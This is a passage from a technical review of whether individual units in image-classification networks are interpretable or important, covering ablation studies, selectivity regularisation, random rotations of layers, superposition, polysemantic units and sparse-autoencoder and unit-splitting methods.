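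Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units. Removing a pair often lowered accuracy by more than the two single removals combined, as in the first row of the table above. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the images of the digit 6 only when both units were missing. Removing one other unit lowered accuracy by 25.4 points overall but raised it by 5.7 points on the digit 5.

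Whether a unit is replaceable also depends on whether the network can retrain. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19 and then trained the damaged network further. After one pass through the training images, its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable, was within one point of the original. When they repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, accuracy still recovered to within four points. The recovery shows only that the network could learn to do without those filters, and the intact network may still have relied heavily on them.

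### Do unlabelled units carry the performance?

Unlabelled units contribute to the network's performance, but these experiments do not show how much. The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared the loss from removing each unit with its IoU, the score that Network Dissection uses to assign labels. Units that matched labelled concepts less closely tended to cause larger overall losses. If labelled units accounted for nearly all of the performance, removing the units that matched more closely should have caused the larger losses.

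This does not mean that lacking a label makes a unit important. A unit that responds to one kind of object is probably active in fewer pictures than one that responds to a common texture, so removing it can change fewer answers. Removing units with larger weights also caused larger losses. Separating these effects would require comparing labelled and unlabelled units with similar weights and activity levels.

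Units that match labelled concepts better seem to matter more for individual classes. Removing a unit with a higher IoU tended to cause a larger loss for the class it affected most, though class selectivity was more strongly related to this loss. Bau and colleagues counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important, and units with higher counts matched concepts better. This seems to conflict with the overall losses that Zhou and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different networks and measures. A unit that ranked fifth for every class would have a count of zero, even if removing it caused the largest overall loss in the layer.

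Bau and colleagues also chose units by label and removed them, but from a network that generates pictures of churches. Across 10,000 pictures, removing the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%. Buildings changed little, except that walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The labelled units therefore help to produce trees, but nearly half the tree area remained, so other units, with weaker tree labels or none, must contribute too. In the same network, switching on 20 door units could add a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky, so whether those units are enough to produce a door depends on the rest of the picture.

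Morcos and colleagues' results do not settle the question, although later papers sometimes cite them as if they did. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, call units with high class selectivity "interpretable units" and report that they are not critical for generalisation. But a unit can have a recognisable function, such as detecting curves, without being selective for a class.

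A better test would compare the loss from removing all the labelled units in a layer with the loss from removing an equal number of unlabelled ones. Removing whole groups would reveal functions that several units share, and keeping only one group at a time would test whether that group is sufficient. The result would still depend on the list of concepts used to label the units. With Broden's list, the curve detectors would probably count as unlabelled, so any loss from removing them would wrongly count as a loss from removing uninterpretable units.

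### Removals in recent models

There seems to be no published test of this kind on a current vision model, though recent studies have removed or replaced other things. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so each ablation deletes one connection and leaves the unit in place. At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% whose removal affected accuracy most, compared with about 10% expected by chance. After the largest 10% were deleted, retraining left accuracy 10 to 20% below the original. Theenduring damage was traced to a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. A network can therefore depend heavily on a few connections, even if it can replace most of a layer's filters.

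The closest recent parallel is *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model. It reports that removing class-specific units affected classification more than removing random units. In one test, removing 26 units that classical music and jazz had in common improved accuracy on country and pop. This supports the view that selective units matter for particular classes, but the comparison was with random units, which are not the same as unlabelled ones.

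Replacing activations can also show that a component matters even if it seems to contain little information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision transformer trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects contained only weak information about the count, but replacing their activations strongly affected the answer. The token that summarises the image already contained the count in those layers, but it influenced the answer only in the final layers. The study examined tokens rather than units, but a unit that looks uninformative on its own might also be essential to a calculation.

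Removing a polysemantic unit removes all its functions at once, so an experimenter cannot tell from the loss which of them the network needed. *DUNE* (2026) offers a way to separate them. For the images that activate a unit strongly, it records how much each unit in the previous layer contributes, and groups images with similar contributions. It then replaces the unit with several sub-units, one for each group, whose activations add up exactly to the original. This replacement does not change the network's output, so an experimenter could then remove one sub-unit to test its function and leave the others in place.

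## Training networks with more or less selective units

Removing a unit from a trained network shows how much that network depends on it, but not whether a network has to develop selective units in order to learn. Later layers learned their weights with the unit in place, so removing it can hurt performance even if a network trained without such a unit would have worked just as well. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units by changing the training objective so that networks developed more or less class selectivity than usual.

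### Selectivity as part of the loss

An image classifier normally learns by minimising the cross-entropy. For one image, this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α · S.

S is the network's mean class selectivity index. They averaged the index over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that deep layers, which have more units, would not dominate the mean. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective. Because training minimises the loss, a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The size of α sets how much selectivity counts relative to classification.

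Suppose α is −1, p is 0.5 and S is 0.35. The loss is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04. If training lowers S to 0.22 without changing p, the loss falls to 0.91. The loss would still fall if p dropped too, as long as p stayed above about 0.44.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images. They also trained ResNet-20 and a variant of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

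### Less selectivity, more selectivity

All three networks could do with much less class selectivity than they normally develop:

| Network | Mean index without the extra term | Mean index with a negative α | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
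| VGG-16 variant | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16 variant | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its best class as it does on average to the others. At 0.12 the ratio is about 1.3, and at 0.01 it is 1.02. ResNet-20 lost only about two points of accuracy when its typical unit hardly favoured any class.

The gain in ResNet-18's accuracy, from 51.6% to 53.6%, is weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, and many constraints improve accuracy on new images when training data are scarce. A comparison with another constraint of similar strength would show whether the gain was specific to reducing selectivity.

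Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. Accuracy in ResNet-20 may have fallen because many units had stopped responding to any image. Leavitt and Morcos replaced the ReLU with a version that lets a fraction of each negative value through. This revived all the dead units, but accuracy barely improved.

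Units that get a high index by responding to only a few images do not explain the early losses either. At α = 0.7, ResNet-20 had lost five points, but most of its units still responded to more than 80% of images.

An edge detector in an early layer can hardly be selective for one class, so rewarding selectivity throughout the network might do harm simply by disrupting early layers. Leavitt and Morcos therefore also tried rewarding it in the last three layers alone, where class selectivity should be most useful. Accuracy still fell at once. Discouraging selectivity in those layers improved ResNet-18 by less than half a point and made ResNet-20 worse. Discouraging it in the first three layers helped ResNet-18 and had little or no effect on ResNet-20. Selectivity thus seems more useful in late layers than in early ones, but increasing it in late layers still did not help the networks.

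### Could the selectivity be hidden?

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing any class information. Suppose a unit gives 1 for buses and 0 for everything else, so its index is 1. If the network adds 9 to every response, the unit gives 10 for buses and 9 for the rest, and its index falls to 1/19, or about 0.05. The next layer can subtract the 9. A network could also mix the responses of several selective units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted combination of the resulting units is.

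Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the weighted combinations of their units that correlate best. Adding constants to the units or mixing them reversibly does not affect the result. If the penalty had caused only such changes, penalised networks should have differed from ordinary ones no more than from each other. They differed more at every value of α except −0.1 in ResNet-18, so the penalty had also changed the layers in some other way. This alone does not show that selectivity had disappeared.

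The second check looked directly for hidden selectivity by searching each layer for the set of mutually perpendicular directions with the highest mean selectivity. It first subtracted the lowest value along each direction, which also removes the effect of adding a constant. The highest mean selectivity it found decreased as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had removed some selectivity from the layer as a whole. In every case, however, the directions it found were more selective than the units.

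In the last two convolutional layers, the best selectivity was nearly the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this is because these layers are close to the output. This makes sense, because the output units have to separate the classes using weighted sums of the values they receive. Late layers therefore probably need class-selective directions, even though they can do without strongly class-selective units.

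### Damaged and adversarial images

Selectivity affects accuracy on altered images as well as on clean photographs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested networks on adversarial images and on images with ordinary damage, such as blur and noise. Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to ordinary damage but less robust to adversarial images.

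ResNet-18's average accuracy on damaged Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2, with gains for all 15 types of damage. The result was similar after adjusting for differences in accuracy on clean images.

To make adversarial images, they used the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The simpler of their two methods computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂loss/∂x),

which changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. The other method repeats this in many smaller steps. For very small changes, the less selective networks kept their advantage on clean images. As the changes grew, the order reversed, and the most selective networks kept the most accuracy.

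Leavitt and Morcos suggest that random damage does less harm when many units share the information about a class. An adversarial change is designed for a particular network, and in a less selective network it can affect many units at once. In support, they found that units' sensitivity to small changes varied less from image to image in less selective networks. This result fits the explanation but does not test it independently, because the penalty changed both selectivity and sensitivity.

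The relationship also held in reverse, as training on adversarial images raised class selectivity and training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each picture, lowered it. Selectivity made no difference to performance on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

### The first pass through the data

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues investigated why ordinary training produces class-selective units if they are largely unnecessary. They followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive groups of layers during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

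They removed units at various points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did more harm in the early epochs than later, but even in the early epochs, removing units in random order did more harm. The network depended more on its selective units than on random ones only in the last group.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three groups, with α = −20. Accuracy fell sharply if the penalty applied from the start, but barely changed if it began after one epoch or later. They conclude that selectivity early in training is critical to its success, and that the selective units found in these layers later on are left over from that phase. They suspect that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use class-selective signals from early layers as a crude shortcut. Consistent with this, early and late layers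 responded more alike in the first epochs.

A network can miss the early peak in selectivity and still learn, provided the penalty ends, so "critical" is too strong a word. When the penalty lasted for only the first four epochs, the network recovered its accuracy by epoch 20.

The penalty may also have disrupted early training because it was about as large as the classification loss. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With α = −20, a mean selectivity index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss. At α = −1, applying the penalty from the start of training made little difference.

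Ranadive and colleagues may have calculated the penalty separately for each batch of training images, as Leavitt and Morcos did. A batch of 4,096 Tiny ImageNet pictures has about 20 per class, but a batch of 256 ImageNet pictures leaves out most of the 1,000 classes and usually has just one picture of any class it includes. With such small batches, a penalty calculated per batch would discourage a unit from responding strongly to any one picture, whatever its class. The penalty did lower class selectivity over the 50,000 validation images, but it may have suppressed other kinds of selectivity too.

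### Batch normalisation and dropout

Common training methods also change how selective units are, as a side effect. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread within a batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it. Many feature maps were highly selective in the networks without it. Batch normalisation greatly reduced class selectivity but increased mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.

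These two changes are compatible. With ten equally common classes, a unit that responds to only one class has an index of 1 and provides 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that responds equally to five classes and not to the other five has an index of only 0.38 but provides 1 bit. Batch normalisation seems to lead to more units of the second kind. The networks trained with it also lost less accuracy as Morcos and colleagues removed more units.

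Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. In their removal experiments, Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, switching off half its feature maps at a time. Overall accuracy was two points lower than in the original network. Removing a single unit after training reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class much less than in the original, and far fewer units matched a labelled concept under Network Dissection. In the layer below, removing a unit reduced accuracy on single classes more than in the original.

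Dropout trains a network to tolerate missing units, so the smaller losses are unsurprising. The fall in the number of labelled units is better evidence that the units themselves changed. Batch normalisation also reduced the harm to single classes, and the network's accuracy was about the same as the original's.

Dropout does not always make units harder to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests 40% dropout in networks trained on part of ImageNet. It scores each unit by using another vision model to compare the images that activate that unit most. Dropout had little effect on ResNets, but it made units in VGG networks clearer and more redundant. Morcos and colleagues had argued that a network could become robust to dropout by copying information into several units, which would produce this redundancy. The two results for dropout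 come from different architectures and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other.

### Training for interpretable units

Zhou and colleagues wrote that designing a training term that improves both accuracy and the interpretability of units was an open problem, and it still seems to be. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the evidence on monosemantic units, which respond to only one feature, as unsettled. One study it cites found that reducing monosemanticity improved performance, while another found that monosemanticity increased with a model's capacity.

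*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) adds a training term that arranges units with related functions into neighbouring clusters, which makes the groups easier to locate. The term lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Replacing the activations of groups of units showed that the clusters worked together, but individual units were no more selective than before, and so no easier to label.

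Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, replaced the usual training algorithm with one that trains each layer on its own objective. They report monosemantic units for increasingly abstract properties in a module trained on CLIP's activations. They also trained whole networks from scratch and achieved the best accuracy among methods of this type. That ranking does not show how much less accurate the method is than ordinary training.

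In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025), replacing the usual loss function with harmonic loss made the weights of a network trained on handwritten digits look like the digits. Its accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 92.50% for the usual loss. But the network connected the pixels directly to the ten outputs, so it had no hidden units to interpret.

### Curves, textures and parts

Leavitt and Morcos's experiments are strong evidence that convolutional image classifiers do not need the class selectivity their hidden units normally develop, but not that they can do without interpretable units. A curve detector probably has a class selectivity index close to zero already, so the penalty would hardly affect it. The same is true of a unit for fur or wheels if enough classes share the feature. A penalised network might even develop more such units, since they carry useful information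 while adding little class selectivity.

One result suggests that selectivity for simple features does matter. Leavitt and Morcos report that Ukita (2018) found that convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units performed better on new images. Removing the most orientation-selective units also harmed performance more than removing less selective ones. Because this evidence comes from correlations and unit removals, it cannot show whether the networks had to learn such units.

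To find out, an experimenter could adapt the training method by showing the network drawn curves during training and calculating the same index with angles in place of classes. The index would compare a unit's mean response to its best angle with its mean response to the others, and penalizing it would directly discourage curve detectors. If this reduced accuracy on photographs more than an equally strong penalty on class selectivity did, single units tuned to curves would seem to matter for learning. The experimenter would still have to check whether the tuning had moved from single units to combinations of them.

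## Why most units resist a label

One can describe a layer of 256 units by its units or, equally well, by 256 other directions, each a weighted combination of the units. If random directions are as easy to label as units, the units have no special status, and the few clear ones are clear by chance. If units are easier to label, something in training must make them so, but this does not explain why so many units still respond to a mixture of things.

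### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared units with random directions. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for image x. Images can be ranked by the activation of unit i, which is φ(x) · e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random vector v, so that every unit contributed, and looked at the highest-ranked images. They did this for a network trained on MNIST digits and for AlexNet, using images from outside the training set.

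In the MNIST network, one unit picked out 0s, 5s and 6s with a round lower stroke, and one random direction picked out 2s with a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet also produced sets of photographs that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of top-ranked images by eye and did not count how many rows were coherent. Top-ranked images are also a weak test, because they can look alike along almost any direction. The MNIST test set has about 1,000 images of each digit. If the network gathers each digit into a tight cluster, one cluster will usually extend furthest along a random direction and supply all ten top images. The row then shows that the network places similar images close together, which is true of the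 whole layer and is little evidence about the direction. They also noted that their analysis does not explain how the layer behaves for the remaining images.

### Rotating a whole layer

Bau and colleagues took this finding as the default assumption and tested it with Network Dissection, which scores how well a unit matches labelled concepts across a whole dataset. They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The rotation replaces the units with 256 perpendicular directions and preserves every distance between images.

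Suppose unit A is 1 for a bed and 0 for a lamp, and unit B is the reverse. Rotating by 45° gives the new values (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The first is 0.71 for both a bed and a lamp, so it no longer distinguishes them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If Q is the rotation matrix, r the rotated activations and g the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) is exactly the original output. A random rotation of 256 units mixes them much more thoroughly, because each original unit typically has a weight of only 1/16 in each new value.

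The rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did. Smaller rotations reduced the number of matched concepts by less. In the longer 2017 version of the study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places-365 and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

The results in that version may also help explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction overlapped with the concept less than the best unit did over the whole dataset. So a random direction can look as good as a unit on the images that activate it most and still match the concept less well on the others. Monarch butterfly unit fc6.1199 showed the same gap between its top 60 images and the rest.

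The 80% figure exaggerates the difference because it is based on the number of concepts with overlap scores above a cut-off of 0.04. Suppose ten concepts score between 0.04 and 0.05. If every score falls by 20%, none remains above the cut-off, and the count falls by 100%. The test shows that units match this list of concepts better than random directions do, but not that they match it five times as well.

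A network can classify about as well when its individual units don't match recognizable concepts. Zhou and colleagues froze AlexNet's convolutional layers, rotated their output, and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without the rotation. But the frozen layers had already learned their filters without the rotation, so the experiment does not show whether a network could learn equally good filters with a fixed rotation in place throughout training.

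### Removing a direction

Zhou and colleagues also compared removing single units with removing random directions, a test that does not depend on a list of concepts. To remove a random direction, they rotated the layer at random, set one of the rotated values to zero, and rotated back. In AlexNet and ResNet-18, this harmed the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the researchers magnified the graph's scale a thousand times to make it visible.

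The random directions did not do less harm because they carried less activity. Erasing direction v from an image's activations removes (φ · v)v. For any full set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …,

Σ (φ · v_i)² = ‖φ‖²,

so the squared amounts removed add up to the same total whichever set one uses. A unit that is silent for most images takes its whole share from a few of them, while a random direction takes a little from nearly all. Larger losses for single classes are what one would expect if activity for a class is concentrated in a few units. This agrees with the rotation test, and it adds that later layers use the concentrated activity.

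### Axes that networks share

Both tests start from categories that people chose. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, asked instead whether separate networks develop the same units. They report that units or neurons were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that the shared axes had practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

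Khosla's group's method is easiest to follow in a later study of language models, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). For each unit in one network, the researchers use part of the data to find the unit in another network whose responses correlate with it most strongly, then measure the pair's correlation on the rest. They then rotate one network's activation space and match the units again. If that network's units were arbitrary, the rotation would not affect how well they match.

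In 12 comparisons between language models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and rotation lowered it in every comparison. A rotation fitted to maximise the match gave a better match than the original units, so de Varda and colleagues describe the axes as only "partially canonical". The decline is much smaller than the 80% in AlexNet, but the two figures are hard to compare. The AlexNet figure depends on a cut-off, which can exaggerate a decline, while the correlations come from matching to the best of many axes, which gives even a rotated network a fair score.

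De Varda and colleagues distinguish convergence from content. An axis can recur across many networks without corresponding to anything people can name. They add that a unit with several functions can still be special if it favours certain information more than a random mixture of units would. A unit that resists a label may therefore be neither random nor useless.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that constraints such as nonlinear activation functions, which act on each unit separately, make some axes better for the task than others. This could lead training to favour units. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue mathematically that any two minimal networks that solve a sufficiently hard task must share their axes if weighted sums and constants can convert one network's activations into the other's. This argument may not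 apply to many real networks, because they often have spare or duplicate units, as the removal experiments showed, and so may not be minimal.

### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known polysemantic unit is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described in *Zoom In*. It responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. It does not seem to be detecting a shared property, such as the resemblance between a face and a grille with headlights on either side, because synthesised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies as separate things, each with its own details.

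Researchers had noticed such units earlier. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) searched for the image that most activated each unit, starting from many different points. For some units in AlexNet's fully connected hidden layers, every starting point led to the same hybrid image, such as a yellow dog merged with a bathtub. For other units in these layers, the search produced one coherent subject, such as an arch or a quail-like bird. The synthesis method could partly explain the hybrids, but the photographs that activated these hidden units were also more varied than those that activated output units.

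*Zoom In* traces one case through the weights. A unit in one layer detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom, but its strongest connections to the next layer go to several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network save units. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still work out which is present from the pattern across several units.

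### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of features x, most of which are zero at any time. The network compresses them into fewer hidden values, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two of these directions and shows how much one feature leaks into another's read-out. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and only two hidden values, and found that the number of features it stored depended on how often they were active. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When they were active less often, it stored four as two opposite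 pairs, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Three features in two hidden values can form a triangle, with directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. Taking b as zero, the read-outs are:

| Active features | Hidden values | Read-outs before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
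| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, and 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the overlaps are negative, so the ReLU removes them and the read-out is perfect. When two features are active at full strength, each loses half its value. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one is lost entirely. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and no later layer can distinguish this from an empty image.

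Whether the triangle is better than storing only two features depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is independently active, at strength 1, in 5% of images. A network that stores two features and rebuilds the third as zero has an average squared error of 0.05. With the triangle, exactly two features are active in 0.71% of images, with an error of 0.5, and all three in 0.0125%, with an error of 3. The average is about 0.004, less than a tenth of the error from dropping a feature. If each feature is active in half of all images, the triangle's average error is 0.56, while dropping a feature gives 0.5.

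The same arrangement can produce a polysemantic unit. If it is rotated by 60°, the first hidden value is 0.5 for feature 1, −1 for feature 2 and 0.5 for feature 3. If feature 1 is a cat's face and feature 3 is the front of a car, this unit responds equally to both. Since h has no ReLU in this model, nothing favours one rotation over another. Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer, in which units stood for single features when features were common, and more units became polysemantic as features became rarer. The same network can therefore have both a tendency to represent features with single units and too few units to give every feature its own.

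### Other ways to get a mixed unit

Superposition requires more features than units, but a unit can respond to several things for other reasons. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen by accident even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. The random starting weights may make one unit slightly better than the others at representing two different features. If training rewards the network for concentrating each feature in one unit, both features can end up in that unit.

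Features can share a unit by chance, just as people in a group can share a birthday. If each of n features is assigned at random to one of m units, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is n(n − 1)/2m. With 200 features and 1,000 units, this is about 20 pairs, even though at least 800 units have no feature. The network could give each feature its own unit without performing worse, but once the network works, training does little to separate them.

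A network may also spread a feature over several units even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. In the lamp and bed example, after the 45° rotation, there are two features and two units, and the features' directions are perpendicular. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites cases where researchers used dimensionality reduction to find directions that encode single features. These cases are evidence that features can lie along combinations of units, but not that features outnumber units.

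Batch normalisation may encourage such spreading. In the 2017 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, an AlexNet with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% against 50.0%), but its units matched far fewer labelled concepts. They suspect that rescaling every unit makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would have an effect like that of their random rotations.

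Some units only seem to respond to unrelated things. The unit that matched "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" may respond to vertical rails, and InceptionV1's unit 4a:406, which responds to curves at three angles, turned out to prefer the tilted rims of cups. Nobody can rule out a shared property for every polysemantic unit, because a property can exist without a word for it. This explanation looks weak for the cat and car unit, since its synthesised images show different details for each subject. It remains a serious possibility when the only evidence about a unit is a few dozen assorted photographs.

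Rotating the features could help distinguish these explanations. If a network has merely rotated its features, the right rotation should produce as many clear directions as there are units, whereas no rotation will be enough if it has more features than units. Wider layers in AlexNet matched more labelled concepts, up to 768 units, but this result does not separate the causes. Extra units should relieve a shortage, but they also reduce accidental collisions and offer more chances to match a concept. Another test is to measure how often the features that share a unit occur together, because superposition favours pairs that rarely do, whereas pure accident would pair features regardless of how often they coincide.

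### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If features lie along overlapping directions, one has to look for those directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions d_i and rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

where f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, which is never negative. Training reduces two quantities together, the error of the reconstruction and the total of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. The second term leaves most features at zero for any one input. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied the method to the five early layers that Olah and colleagues had catalogued unit by unit.

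The autoencoder for layer 3b had eight times as many features as inputs. To save computing time, Gorton trained it only on the layer's branch with five-by-five filters, where the curve detectors are. She sampled ten positions from each image, favouring those with strong activations because most positions show backgrounds that hardly activate the network. She trained it on five billion examples in total.

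She then examined features using photographs sampled from ten equal bands of activation, synthesised images, and the drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used for the original ten units. Some features closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles between those of the known detectors.

Autoencoder features also separated the functions of mixed units. Olah and colleagues could not classify one unit in the second layer, which Gorton's autoencoder divides into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. A unit in 3b that responds to boundaries with fur on one side became a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature.

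One of the layer's double curve detectors is a harder case. Its three main features were single curves at two different angles and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a fault of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the single curve features rose. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the experimenter's choice of λ affects whether the unit seems to have one function or two.

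Gorton presents her results as examples and says she has not defended the general trend systematically. She does not report how accurately InceptionV1 classifies images when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. She also does not run the autoencoder on a network with random weights, which would show how many curve features the method finds in a network that has not learned any.

The new curve features have another possible interpretation. Fel and colleagues found that the layer represents a curve's angle as a continuous loop. An autoencoder that approximates this loop with separate directions has to place them at points along it, and with more features it covers the loop more finely. On this interpretation, the "missing" detectors are convenient points for approximating the loop, and their number depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

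### Splitting a unit without loss

*DUNE* instead works on one unit at a time. It groups the inputs that activate a unit most strongly by the contributions from the previous layer, then creates one sub-unit per group and divides the original unit's incoming weights among them. A weight that matters clearly more for some groups goes to those groups' sub-units, and all the sub-units share every other weight equally.

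A unit that computes 2 × dog snout + 2 × violin strings + 1 × straight edge could be split into two sub-units with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). For a picture with a snout and an edge, the original unit gives 3, while the sub-units give 2.5 and 0.5. For violin strings and an edge, the sub-units give 0.5 and 2.5. In both cases, the sub-units' outputs before any nonlinear step add up to the original value.

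The main test used the final layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, and compared the result with several sparse autoencoders. Most methods in the comparison had eight times as many features as the layer had units. Two scores, both percentages, measure how clear a unit is. Image similarity compares the network's own activations for the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. Concept prediction is the correlation between a unit's activation and a prediction from one named concept, measured on images not used to choose that concept. The last two columns show how much of the original layer is preserved.

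| Method | Image similarity | Concept prediction | Variance kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 47.8% | 77.6% |

The scores in the last two columns are perfect because any division of the weights, even a random one, would preserve the total. Only the first two columns can show that the sub-units are meaningful, and the sub-units score much better than the original units in both. In concept prediction, they lead the Archetypal autoencoder by only about one point, with a standard deviation of 0.85 over three runs.

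Concept prediction is the more demanding score because it covers the whole range of activation. After the split, a single concept explains only about 12% of the variance in a typical sub-unit's activation (a correlation of 0.34), up from about 1% for the original units.

A third measure ranked the methods differently. Three vision-language models chose the more coherent of two image grids, each showing the nine images that most strongly activated one unit. DUNE's units won 67% of their comparisons and the original units won 43%. Semi-NMF, a simple linear method, had the highest rate, 78%, although it kept only 57% of the variance. A method can evidently produce units with coherent top images even when it discards much of what the layer represents.

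The sub-units were also useful for changing a model's behaviour. The researchers asked an image-captioning model whether a picture contained an object, such as a cake, identified the sub-units that contributed most to a "yes", and pushed their activations strongly negative. At several rates of successfully removing the object from the caption, the new captions kept more of the other objects than captions made by suppressing original units or autoencoder features. This is evidence that the model uses the sub-units, and such evidence is rare for learned parts of vision models. It does not show that suppressing a sub-unit removes only the concept in its label.

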